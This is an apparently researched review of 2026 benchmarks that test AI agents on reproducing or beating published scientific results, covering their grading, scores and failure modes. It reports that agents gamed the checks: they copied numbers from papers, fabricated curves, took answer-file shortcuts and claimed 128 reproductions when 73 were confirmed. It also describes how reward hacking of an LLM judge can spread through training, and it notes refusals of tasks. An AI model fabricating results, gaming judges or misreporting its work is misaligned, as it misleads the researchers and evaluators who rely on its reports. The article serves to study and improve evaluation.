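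Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric doesn't reward details such as the range of an axis. Every rubric covers visual similarity to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to its method, use of the available computing time, and honesty. The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Unlike SimpleJudge, it can explore the agent's workspace and rerun the code. It has ten minutes to give each part a mark between 0 and 1, and the final score is the average.

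To test the judge, Falck and colleagues asked 19 people with doctoral training to rank six attempts at a task from best to worst. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
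|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Replica's judge and people | 0.19 | About 60% |
| A judge with one general prompt and people | 0.15 | About 58% |
| Replica's judge, marking twice | 0.66 | 83% |

Replica's judge was much more consistent with itself than with the experts. The experts also often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any judge could match them. Falck and colleagues picked the ten tasks where their judge and the simpler one differed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may differ.

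When Replica's judge and the judge with a general prompt disagreed about which of two attempts was better, people sided with Replica's judge 63% of the time. A lead at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. These results suggest that Replica's judge ranks attempts somewhat better than chance and perhaps better than a judge with a general prompt. This is a weaker claim than Falck and colleagues' conclusion that their judge "reliably captures human taste".

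### Training an agent on the judge's marks

Falck and colleagues also used the judge to train an agent called Faraday, starting from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Faraday decides which experiments to run and can use Codex as a tool to do the programming. During training, it attempted each task eight times, and the judge scored every attempt. Training then made the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely and those in the lower-scoring attempts less likely.

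In the later stages, the researchers averaged three marks per attempt to reduce noise. The judge also estimated how much each step contributed to the result, so that training could reward the important steps more. Without these estimates, training collapsed after about 50 rounds.

Falck and colleagues then compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each running in its own company's coding agent. According to the judge, Faraday did better than both on 73% of the 242 training tasks and on 60% of 68 held-out tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. Its average score on the held-out tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's.

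Some of Faraday's lead could come from learning what this judge rewards. Faraday had never seen the tasks, but it had trained for hundreds of rounds on scores from the same kind of judge, and the other two agents had not. Bias towards the judge's own model is a smaller concern, because the judge ran on GPT-5.5 and still ranked Claude above the GPT-5.5 agent.

Two further tests suggest that Faraday learned more than how to score well with the judge. In the first, Falck and colleagues repeatedly rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions using the judge's feedback. Its scores hardly improved, so a better prompt was not an easy way to raise them. In the second, 11 experts ranked attempts without knowing which agent had made them. They put Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 rankings, or 71%, compared with the third expected by chance. But the researchers had chosen only cases where the judge already put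 Faraday at least 0.2 points ahead. The experts therefore confirmed many of the judge's clearest verdicts, but the study cannot show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

Training an agent on a judge's scores can make the judge less reliable, because it rewards attempts that exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose seven honest attempts at a task each score 0.5, while an eighth invents its results, fools the judge and scores 0.9. The average is 0.55, so training makes inventing results more likely and honest work slightly less likely. Behaviour that began in one attempt in eight can become the agent's normal behaviour. JudgeEval's F1 of 0.83 doesn't measure this risk, since it was calculated on submissions that nobody had optimised to fool the judge. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes in PaperBench and call for tests with deliberately deceptive submissions.

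Researchers disagree about how serious the exploitation of language-model judges will be. Falck and colleagues suggest that a judge that reviews a whole attempt afterwards is harder to exploit than a fixed test, and they hid the rubrics from Faraday, but they say it is not yet known whether this works at larger scale. Pombal and colleagues expect that if a model trains on marks from a judge that favours its output, the bias would speed up the exploitation. *PaperGym*, a system for training models to plan research, addresses another loophole, which is that a model can earn marks by paraphrasing the question if the question and the rubric come from the same passage of a paper.

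Hiding the rubric is probably not enough, because the agent gradually learns from its marks during training what the rubric rewards. A stronger check would be to have people, or a judge not used in training, mark a random sample of the trained agent's work.

### Rubrics or execution alone

Hidden tests avoid many of these problems. They are cheap to run, they usually give the same verdict every time, and their results aren't biased toward one company's models. Pombal and colleagues could measure the judges' bias only because they had real test results to compare with. Zero2Repo, a benchmark for building repositories from specifications, excludes LLM judges by design.

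Rubrics are most useful when the method matters as much as the output. One Replica task concerns Voyager, a game-playing agent that learns skills while exploring and then uses them on new tasks. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library of skills for solving the new tasks, so it skipped the learning that the experiment was about. A test that only compared the final figure with the original could have passed this attempt, but a judge that reads the code can notice that the skills were supplied rather than learned.

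Rubrics also give partial credit, without which o1 would have scored zero in PaperBench's 12-hour tests. But this credit depends on the rubric items that assess code, where the judge is least accurate.

As a compromise, PaperBench runs the code first and then has the judge read the output. This seems to help, since the judge's F1 is 0.94 on Result Match rubric items and 0.72 on code items, though comparing results may simply be easier than checking code. Benchmark designers could go further by using ordinary programs to check anything with a definite answer, such as whether a script finished or a number falls within a set range, and using the judge only for questions about the method.

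## Matching published numbers and claims in several sciences

PaperBench gives much of its credit for code, so an agent can earn a moderate score without obtaining any of a paper's results. Four benchmarks from 2026 put more weight on the results, which may be numbers, curves or claims that some effect exists. One covers only machine learning, and the others draw on physics, engineering, chemistry, biology and the social sciences, with tasks such as simulating an antenna or analysing survey data.

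### What the agent receives and what counts as success

Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, set 30 tasks from published physics papers. More than 20 research groups at Peking University's School of Physics contributed them, and they span 11 subfields. The agent receives the full paper and instructions that list the required outputs. It writes the code from scratch, runs it in a container and saves its results as tables of numbers. A grading agent then compares these with tables that a physicist produced by reproducing the paper beforehand. The overall score is a weighted sum of four marks:

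overall = 0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

The method mark covers whether the agent identified the right formulas and algorithms, and the code mark covers whether its program implements them faithfully. The data mark depends on how closely the numbers match the published ones, and the completeness mark on whether all the required files exist. An attempt counts as an end-to-end reproduction only if it scores above 0.9 on all four.

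In PRBench the agent has to write its own simulation code, but *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the software that specialists use, such as Ansys HFSS, which calculates how antennas radiate. The AI organisation UniPat AI published the benchmark in October 2026. It has 93 tasks in 12 research areas, from antennas and optical chips to computational chemistry and robotics. The agent also gets the paper and a specification of the experiment and the evidence it must produce. Each task has a time limit of between 4 and 72 hours.

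As in PaperBench, the evaluators run the agent's reproduce.sh script afresh. They first delete any earlier results and cut off internet access, and they mark only what this run produces. Ordinary programs check requirements such as units and numerical tolerances, and the language model GPT-5.6-sol judges those that need scientific interpretation. The hidden rubrics contain 3,168 requirements in three groups: Modelling (whether the agent set up the right system), Execution (whether the simulation ran properly) and Validation (whether the results support the paper's claim). A task counts as fully reproduced if its weighted score is above 90%.

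*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 machine-learning papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and fixes one target for each before any agent starts. The target comes from the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. For example, the target for SharpZO, a method for adapting models that link images with text, is 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. The agent's result has to fall within the paper's stated tolerance or, if the paper gives none, within 5% of the target. For a target of 79.42%, the 5% rule accepts anything from about 75.4% to 83.4%. For some other papers, the agent has to beat a baseline or clear a threshold.

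The agent knows the target but not the exact settings that produce it. It also gets whatever the paper's authors released, which determines the paper's tier:

- **Run:** the authors released code, data and trained models.
- **Retrain:** the trained models are missing, so the agent must train its own.
- **Reimplement:** the code is missing, so the agent must write it.

Each attempt gets up to 8, 32 or 96 hours on an Nvidia H100, a high-end GPU. Claude Sonnet 5 then audits the files and logs and scores the attempt from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as a reproduction.

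Social scientists often use "replication" differently, to mean testing a published claim on new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 claims from fields such as economics, psychology and sociology. Human teams had already tested these claims on new data for SCORE, a US research programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science. The new data met the human team's criteria for a successful replication in 20 of the 39 cases.

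The agent starts with the original paper and the claim. It extracts the details of the study, searches the web for suitable new data, plans an analysis, runs it and gives a verdict. The claim passes if the effect has the same direction as in the original study and is statistically significant at the 5% level. Nguyen and colleagues supply the new data for the analysis whatever the agent found, because a failed search would spoil every later step. In their main test they also supply existing analysis code. A language model marks most of the 3,128 checkpoints, but the final verdict is marked right or wrong by whether it matches the human team's.

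### How often agents reached the result

No agent in PRBench reproduced a paper end to end. The table shows average percentage scores over three attempts per task. Codex and OpenCode are the scaffolds.

| Agent | Method | Code | Data | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 78 | 43 | 21 | 92 | 34 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 72 | 36 | 16 | 90 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 61.9 | 22 | 11.4 | 80.6 | 20.6 |
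| DeepSeek V3.2 in OpenCode | 63.2 | 19.3 | 8.9 | 84.2 | 18.5 |
| Minimax 2.7 in OpenCode | 55.6 | 16.3 | 10 | 86 | 18 |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 50.5 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 67 | 17.9 |

The best agent's score of 34% slightly overstates its performance. About 8.5 of those points came from identifying the method and submitting the right files, and only 12.6 of a possible 60 came from the data.

The models in PaperBenchX are several months newer, and some of them did reproduce papers in full:

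| Model | Average score | Validation score | Tasks fully reproduced (of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 52.8% | 13 (13.98%) |
| Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 51.1% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 58.0% | 50.4% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.1% | 45.3% | 9 |
| Opus 5 | 52.5% | 47.8% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 42.3% | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8% | 41.7% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5% | 41.1% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 37.1% | 7 |
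| HY3 | 27.5% | 19.7% | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead of one task over Fable 5.1 means very little. The two Fable models refused 11 and 13 of the tasks, and Opus 5 took over those tasks, so their scores partly reflect the work of a weaker model. The judge, like GPT-6 Astra, is from OpenAI, which matters when the margin is this small.

All 80 full reproductions came from just 22 of the 93 tasks. Average scores ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, so the overall average depends heavily on the mix of fields.

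The rise from zero in PRBench to 14% in PaperBenchX seven months later does not measure progress, because the two tests differ. PaperBenchX uses different papers, provides professional simulators, and has a looser pass rule that lets a strong mark in one area make up for a weak one elsewhere.

In RECLAIM, the auditor confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts, one attempt per model and paper:

| Model | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33 papers) | Reimplement (33 papers) |
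|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) |

Every model did worst when it had to write the code itself. Chance does not easily explain DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 12%, but it could explain the drop from 41% to 27%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these rates are weak evidence of how the strongest agents available in September 2026 would perform. Computing time was not the main obstacle, since unsuccessful attempts used an average of 29% of their GPU allowance.

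In ReplicatorBench, GPT-5 agreed with the human teams on 30 of the 39 claims, o3 on 26, GPT-4o on 24 and GPT-5-mini on 19. Always answering that the claim had passed would have matched the teams on 20. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Finding data was the weakest part of the work. Of the 19 claims that needed data available online, GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 and every required source for only three. The marking was also generous, since the home page of the US Census Bureau's data site counted as a correct answer when the required source was a particular file on that site.

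### From the right method to the wrong number

Agents got much higher marks for method than for data on PRBench, which means they often knew what a paper had done but couldn't do it themselves. One task on the structure of atomic nuclei shows how this happens.

The paper uses the Skyrme–Hartree–Fock method, which treats each proton or neutron as moving in an average field that all the particles create together. The field determines where the particles are likely to be, but their positions also determine the field. A program has to solve this circular problem in a loop:

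1. Guess how the particles are distributed.
2. Calculate the field that this distribution creates.
3. Solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for the particles in that field. This gives each particle's energy and a new distribution.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new distribution, and stop when it no longer changes.

In symbols, the loop looks for a set of wave functions ψ that satisfy two equations at once:

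h[ρ] ψᵢ = εᵢ ψᵢ

ρ(r) = |ψ₁(r)|² + |ψ₂(r)|² + … + |ψₙ(r)|²

Here ρ is the density of particles at point r, εᵢ is the energy of particle i, and h[ρ] stands for the particle's motion and the field acting on it, both of which depend on the density. The full method also includes spin-orbit coupling, which makes a particle's energy depend on how its spin lines up with its orbit.

The agent solved a simplified Schrödinger equation in a field that it had fixed in advance, in effect carrying out step 3 without the loop. Its program ran and gave binding energies and nuclear sizes reasonably close to the right values. But the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts (MeV), and the benchmark allows an error of 0.5 MeV. Qiu and colleagues explain that these energies are very sensitive to the feedback between the particles and the field, which the agent had removed.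 They found that runs with substitutions like this tended to get high method marks and very low data marks.

In another task, which was to reconstruct a very short laser pulse from its spectrum, a much smaller mistake did just as much damage. The standard software routine needs the frequencies in an unusual order, and the agent left out the command that rearranges them. As a result, the centre of the pulse moved from time zero to 500 femtoseconds before it, outside the period of interest, and the program reported intensities of almost zero throughout, with no error message. Qiu and colleagues found that mistakes in turning formulas into code were the most widespread kind of failure, and that agents almost never worked backwards from a strange result to its cause.

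PaperBenchX shows a similar pattern with newer models. In 304 attempts the agent scored at least 80% on both Modelling and Execution, but only 53 of these were full reproductions. One task concerns a coupler that should pass light into an optical chip equally well whatever the light's polarisation. GPT-6 Astra got full marks for Execution but 41.9% for Validation. For one polarisation, its simulated coupling was only 0.0474 at one of the required lengths, where 1 is perfect coupling. The task has 39 variants, and Wu and colleagues recommend checking one case of each kind before running them all.

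The most common mistake in RECLAIM, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was rebuilding the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually tested that part against a reported figure before spending GPU time on the full experiment. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but still missed the target, and the cause of these failures is harder to establish.

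Checking that a program runs is not enough, as one ReplicatorBench attempt shows. The agent was translating an analysis from R, a language popular with statisticians, into Python, and the new program crashed because it had not loaded its data. The agent fixed the crash by loading data_clean.rds, but the original analysis used data_clean_5pct.rds. Both files existed, so the program finished normally and led the agent to the wrong conclusion.

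### Right numbers reached by wrong methods

The agent's simplified model might have passed if PRBench had checked only the binding energies and sizes of the nuclei. A matching number is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent may have copied it from the paper, adjusted a curve until it fitted, or used a wrong model that happens to give the right answer for one quantity.

Simulations add another possibility. Many of them divide space into small cells, and the answer changes as the cells get smaller. A simulation has converged when further refinement makes almost no difference. Suppose a paper reports a value of 11, and an agent leaves an important term out of its equations, so that their exact solution is 10. Suppose also that cells of width h add an error of 4h²:

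| Cell width | Agent's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 + 4 × 0.25 = 11.00 |
| 0.25 | 10 + 4 × 0.0625 = 10.25 |
| 0.125 | 10 + 4 × 0.0156 = 10.06 |

With the widest cells, the two errors cancel and the agent matches the paper exactly. The match disappears with smaller cells, so a careful grader asks for results at several cell sizes. But convergence doesn't prove that the model is right, since the answers here converge on 10, which is not the paper's value. In a PaperBenchX task about a smartphone antenna, Opus 5 used more than half a million cells for each of two designs, and its results changed by less than 0.01 in the last refinement. They still missed the paper's main target for how much of the signal the antenna reflects back.

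PaperBenchX has the most thorough defences of the four. Deleting old results and rerunning the script stops an agent from submitting a leftover file. The evaluators also require the raw output behind each number and, where it matters, a record of convergence. In one task, for example, the agent must simulate an optical grating and find the wavelengths at which light resonates inside it. The agent has to repeat the simulation at finer settings, show that the power leaving the grating accounts for the power entering it, and confirm the resonances by a separate calculation. If it can't identify a resonance, it must report that rather than fill in the paper's value. Wu and colleagues also tested their graders with deliberately faulty submissions, including incomplete simulator logs and results copied from one design to another.

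To catch invented results, PRBench relies on a separate mark for code, reference data for many points and a grading agent that looks for fabrication. It caught some. In a task about chains of interacting quantum particles, an agent skipped the main part of the simulation and drew smooth decay curves from typed-in constants. The curves were wrong by orders of magnitude in several figures, so a comparison with the reference data alone would have failed them. This case therefore doesn't show whether the grader would notice an invented curve that was close to the right one.

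In RECLAIM, the auditor traces each number back to the command that produced it and can recalculate it from the saved output. A serious violation, such as copying the number from the paper, sets the score to zero, and this happened in 53 attempts. The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions in total, but the auditor confirmed only 73. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming only 19 of its 27 confirmed reproductions.

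However, the auditor never reruns the experiment, and the agent can edit the logs that the auditor reads. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore tell the auditor to treat everything in the logs as unverified. Compared with the judgments of people who marked the same attempts without seeing its decisions, the auditor's F1 for identifying successful reproductions was 0.82, so some of the 73 are probably mistakes. The default tolerance of five per cent is another weakness. For SharpZO's target, it is about four percentage points of accuracy, which in machine learning can be more than the difference between a new method and its rival.

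Of these benchmarks, ReplicatorBench is the one where an agent can most easily reach the right answer by a wrong method, because there are only two possible verdicts. Agents also receive separate scores for planning, running and interpreting the analysis, which should expose lucky guesses, but these scores depend on which model is the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, GPT-5 scored 91% for interpretation and GPT-4o scored 82%. With GPT-5 as judge, the scores for the same work fell to 77% and 53%. Human graders' scores agreed more closely with GPT-4o's than with GPT-5's, so the lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

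### Agent failure or faulty paper

An agent can also fail because the paper leaves out something essential or because its result was never reliable. People run into these problems too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort by Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without the authors' code and succeeded with 162.

In PRBench and PaperBenchX, an expert tries to reproduce each result before any agent starts. The benchmark keeps the task only if the expert succeeds, so agents are tested only on results that can be obtained. In PaperBenchX, the expert's solution also has to run from a clean copy of the final container within the final time limits, so broken software or too little computing power can't explain an agent's failure. Preparing and checking the tasks took people with doctoral-level expertise more than 1,000 hours, or about ten hours per task.

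The paper may still not have contained enough information. Qiu and colleagues excluded papers that omit essential steps, but they report that agents had trouble with details that papers only partly specify, such as starting values or when a calculation should stop. The agents tended to fill these gaps with the most common choice, whether or not it suited the paper. An expert may fill them correctly from experience in the field. An agent that fails in this way lacks the expert's judgement, which is a different problem from misreading the instructions.

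In some cases, the error is more clearly the agent's. One paper in PRBench, about the force that binds quarks, uses the letter k for a quantity called the string tension. The paper uses its notation consistently, but the agent took k for κ, a parameter common in modern software for such calculations, and so mixed two incompatible sets of equations.

RECLAIM can't establish what caused its 76 near misses. The researchers confirmed that the files each task needs exist, but nobody reproduced the papers on the same computers. A miss could come from the agent's mistake, different hardware, or the random numbers that a training run starts with. For seven papers, the settings in the released files also differ from those in the paper. Repeating the agent's experiment with other random numbers would show how much the result normally varies, and a human reproduction could help identify the other causes.

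ReplicatorBench is the only one of the four benchmarks that deliberately includes claims that failed to replicate, so it can test whether an agent recognises a negative result. This matters for anyone using agents to check the literature. GPT-5's 77% accuracy suggests it can do this to some extent when it has the data and code, but its agreement with the human teams fell when it had to write the code itself. A failed replication on new data doesn't prove that the original paper was wrong, because the new sample may differ in ways that affect the result.

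Separating the two causes properly would require an independent expert to try to reproduce each paper with exactly the materials the agent gets. The benchmark would then keep the papers the expert failed to reproduce and give agents credit for working out why.

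## Reproduction when the authors' code is supplied or partly deleted

PaperBench bars agents from using the authors' code, so an agent can fail because it misread the method, programmed it badly or couldn't get anything to run. Supplying some of the code helps to separate these causes. An agent with the complete code only has to install it, run it and find the right number in the output. If the benchmark's designers delete a few functions, the agent must also turn part of the paper into code, but the rest of the code already works. If they delete the paper's whole contribution, they can ask the agent to write a version that performs better than the original.

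### Rerunning the complete code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) was one of the first benchmarks to test whether agents can rerun a paper's code. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences, with three levels of difficulty for each paper. At the Hard level, the agent gets the paper's code, its data and a README file (the authors' notes on the project). It must work out which software to install and which scripts to run, then answer questions about the results. In 2024 CORE-Agent, an agent built for the benchmark, scored 60% on the easiest level.

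Progress on the Hard level was slow at first. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5, both using the CORE-Agent scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page gives a score of 77.8%, apparently from before the grading was corrected. After fixing a few grading errors and checking the runs for three days, the leaderboard's team published the post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

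Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, read the logs of strong agents to see what the high scores meant. They found 15 task errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, which typically let the agent read the answer from a document already in the folder without running the experiment. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to expose these problems. The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. The top agent solved all of them, and the next four each missed one.

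The choice of scaffold still makes a large difference:

| Version | Model | In CORE-Agent | In the model company's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 46.7% |
| v1.1 | GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% |
| v1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% |

GPT-5.4 nearly doubled its score with OpenAI's scaffold instead of the older CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 did slightly better with CORE-Agent, but by only three tasks and with a different reasoning setting. The low scores of 2025 were therefore partly due to CORE-Agent.

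Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 of the remaining failures. In 18, the agent computed the wrong quantity, and in 14 it spent all its time on repairs that didn't work. The agents were also bad at judging their own answers. In repeated runs of five OpenAI models, 93% of attempts succeeded, but the models' average stated confidence was 32%, and higher confidence wasn't associated with correct answers. Someone using such an agent to check a paper therefore can't rely on it to point out its own doubtful results.

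All the papers in CORE-Bench come from Code Ocean, a site where researchers publish code in a form that others can run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this choice because it favours projects that were already reproducible. This is useful for testing agents, since every task should have an obtainable answer, but it makes the score a poor predictor of success on an arbitrary paper, whose code may not run for anyone. In *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), an AI-assisted workflow reproduced 87% of 92 political science studies from start to finish, and the failures came from incomplete materials.

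### From testing agents to checking a literature

Once agents can rerun code reliably, researchers can use them to check published work in bulk. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) did this for five leading economics journals in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. These journals ask authors to publish a replication package with the article's code and, where possible, its data. The workflow ran on 4,452 packages and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

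A discrepancy here is a mismatch between a published finding and the workflow's result when it repeats the calculation. It could come from an error in copying a table, a package that differs from the code the authors finally used, newer software or a mistake by the language model. The headline total is the number of mismatches the workflow flagged. It does not separate trivial mismatches from ones that change a conclusion, or show how many were confirmed by people. The total is also provisional because the computing was less complete for appendices than for the main articles.

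The figure looks hard to square with *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, in which researchers reran the analyses in 110 articles from leading journals and found more than 85% of the published claims reproducible. But the two studies count different things. An article gets a flag if anything in it fails to match, and an economics article can report hundreds of values. Suppose an article has 100 values, each with an independent 1.5% chance of a mismatch. The chance of at least one mismatch is

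1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

so a literature in which 98.5% of the numbers are right could still produce flags in about four articles out of five. The real error rate is unknown, and errors within an article tend to come together, but the example shows why 78% of articles with flags does not mean that 78% of articles are wrong.

Experts also need to check the errors that a language model flags. In November 2026 a widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) includes a review by Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist who checked a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first "error" was a paper's statement that its simulations agreed with observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, so he did not consider it an error. He did not choose the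 claims at random, so his review gives no false-alarm rate for the others, and astrophysical arguments leave more room for interpretation than a number in an economics table. Still, the review is a reason to treat the 3,460 articles as a list of articles to check.

Besides rerunning the packages, Schwartz and colleagues used them to test how far the results of 1,908 articles depend on individual observations. In 963 of these articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. They also used the workflow to try to improve the original authors' programs, and in 496 articles it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

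### Deleting some of the functions

Masking benchmarks test, on a small scale, whether an agent can turn a method into code, a skill that rerunning existing code does not test. Designers delete selected functions from a working repository, and the agent must reimplement them from the paper's description. AutoExperiment (Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this for machine-learning papers. *NatureBench* (2026) lists it as having 85 tasks, graded against known correct outputs. LMR-Bench uses the same design for research on language models.

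Kim and colleagues vary how many functions are missing, and agents' success falls quickly as the number rises. Some of this fall would occur even if each function stayed equally hard to write. If an agent has a 90% chance of writing each function correctly and the experiment needs all of them, its chance of success is 90% with one function missing, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Scores would have to fall faster than this to show that each function becomes harder to write as more are removed. They might well do so, because a call to a missing function shows its name, its inputs and what the program does with the result, and each further deletion removes some of these hints.

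Masking more and more of the same repository isolates the effect of missing code better than comparing papers that come with different materials, because the paper stays the same. In RECLAIM, for example, agents did worst on the papers whose code was missing, but those papers may also have been harder in other ways.

### Keeping the data and withholding all the code

In the social sciences, researchers can withhold all the code and still give the agent a well-defined problem, since the original data are often available. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts a description of the methods from each of 48 papers. The agents get this description and the data, but never the code, the results or the paper itself, so they can't adjust an analysis to match the published answer. The system then compares the agents' results with the original tables cell by cell and traces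 each discrepancy back to find its cause.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gives the model even less guidance, with only the data and the claim to test. The results are effect sizes in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The model produced valid estimates for 169 studies. Its average estimate for a study was within 0.05 of the published one in 24% of these studies and within 0.20 in 50%. A d of 0.2 is by convention a small effect, so the looser limit can accept an estimate of zero when the paper reported a small effect.

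These rates are far below the 87% for rerunning in political science, but the gap reflects missing information as well as the agents' ability. Two competent analysts testing the same claim with the same data may exclude different participants or adjust for different variables, and so get different estimates. The authors' code records those choices, so without it or a full description of the methods, the agent has to guess them.

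### Deleting the contribution and asking for better

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) remove the code that implements a paper's main contribution from its repository and leave everything that code depends on. The agent has to write a replacement that performs better than the original. The benchmark, led from the University of California, Berkeley, has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. All but one of the tasks, a code-breaking challenge, come from a paper's code.

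One task is based on SVG-EAR, a method for speeding up models that generate video. Such models spend most of their time on attention, the calculation that relates each part of a video to the others. SVG-EAR calculates some blocks of attention exactly and estimates the rest. An attempt goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the repository without the attention code. The rest of the program still calls the missing functions, and the agent may edit only the files that contained them.
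2. It works for up to five hours with no internet access, so it can't download the authors' version.
3. Whenever it likes, it submits a patch. A separate judging program tests the patch on a development set and returns a score, but does not reveal the authors' score.
4. The agent names one patch as final, and the judging program tests it on cases the agent has never seen.

The new code passes only if, on every video clip, it takes at most 0.96 times as long as the authors' code and stays within narrow limits on three measures of image quality. An agent that reproduced the deleted code exactly from memory would fail, because its code would be no faster than the original.

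Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). Each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half, and 16 tasks were not passed by any agent. Each agent tried each task once. If the tasks were a random sample of similar work, the 95% margin of error on Opus 5.5's result would be about 14 percentage points either way.

The leaderboard has grown since the October 2026 paper. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that it covered 20 models. Opus 5.5 still led with 28 passes, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with 26 each. Argon's figure is higher than in the October paper, presumably because of newer runs. The leading models cost roughly $17 to $40 per task.

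Code that fails in FrontierCS 2 can still be respectable engineering, because a run must meet every threshold to pass. On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra's code was faster than the authors' on every clip and, on average, closer to the exact calculation, but it failed because image quality fell outside the limits on two clips. Mang and colleagues also give each run a score from 0 to 100, and most of the runs that beat the authors on this score still missed at least one threshold.

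A passing solution can also have drawbacks that the score doesn't reflect. One task is to redesign a circuit that decides which packet a network device sends next. Opus 5.5 produced the fastest circuit, partly by moving counters from memory into registers, which are quicker to reach. It came first because the judging program measured speed and correctness, but its circuit used more of the chip's logic than any other passing design and could not serve queues as large as the original was built for. Gemini 4 Argon's passing design was slower but stayed close to the original's size, and an engineer might reasonably prefer it.

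### Beating published results without the authors' code

*NatureBench* withholds both the paper and its code from the agent. Its 90 tasks come from papers published between 2022 and 2025 in ten Nature-family journals, and cover subjects such as protein biology, molecular design and physical modelling. An automated pipeline filtered about 5,500 papers, keeping those with a machine-learning problem, public data and a claim to the best result so far. The agent gets a description of the problem and the data, but nothing that reveals the paper's method or identity. A program scores the agent's predictions against hidden answers.

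The benchmark measures each result by g, the gap between the agent's score and the published score as a fraction of the published score. An agent surpasses the paper only if g is greater than 0.1, so small differences don't count as wins. A second check looks for invented output and attempts to exploit the scoring feedback. Of the 12 agents tested, all without web search, Claude Opus 4.7 did best. It surpassed the published result on 16 of 90 tasks (17.8%) and matched it on 47.8%. These figures are weak evidence of what current agents would score, because Opus 4.7 is several versions behind the model that led FrontierCS 2.

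Both benchmarks avoid most of the problems of grading replications. Grading a replication requires a tolerance around the published number and usually a judge to check the method. When the goal is to beat the paper's result, a higher score is better and any honest method is allowed, so an ordinary program can do most of the grading. Because the test cases are hidden, an agent also gains nothing by copying the published number into its output.

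The comparison still has to be fair to the paper. Mang and colleagues run the authors' code themselves and measure the agent's code on the same workloads. In *NatureBench*, the score to beat comes from the paper's text, tables or figures. The pipeline checks its scoring program against the authors' outputs only where these were released. A small difference from the paper in how the program scores predictions or divides the data could make the published result easier or harder to beat.

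The skills the agent needs also change. Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy. One agent replicates the paper by rebuilding its method faithfully and gets 80%. Another beats the paper without replicating it, by training a standard model for longer and getting 90%. The second case is common in *NatureBench*, where 45.5% of the confirmed successes came from turning the scientific problem into a familiar kind of prediction task. Among the failures, 45.1% came from choosing the wrong method and 24.4% from too little computing. Misreading the task was not a main cause.

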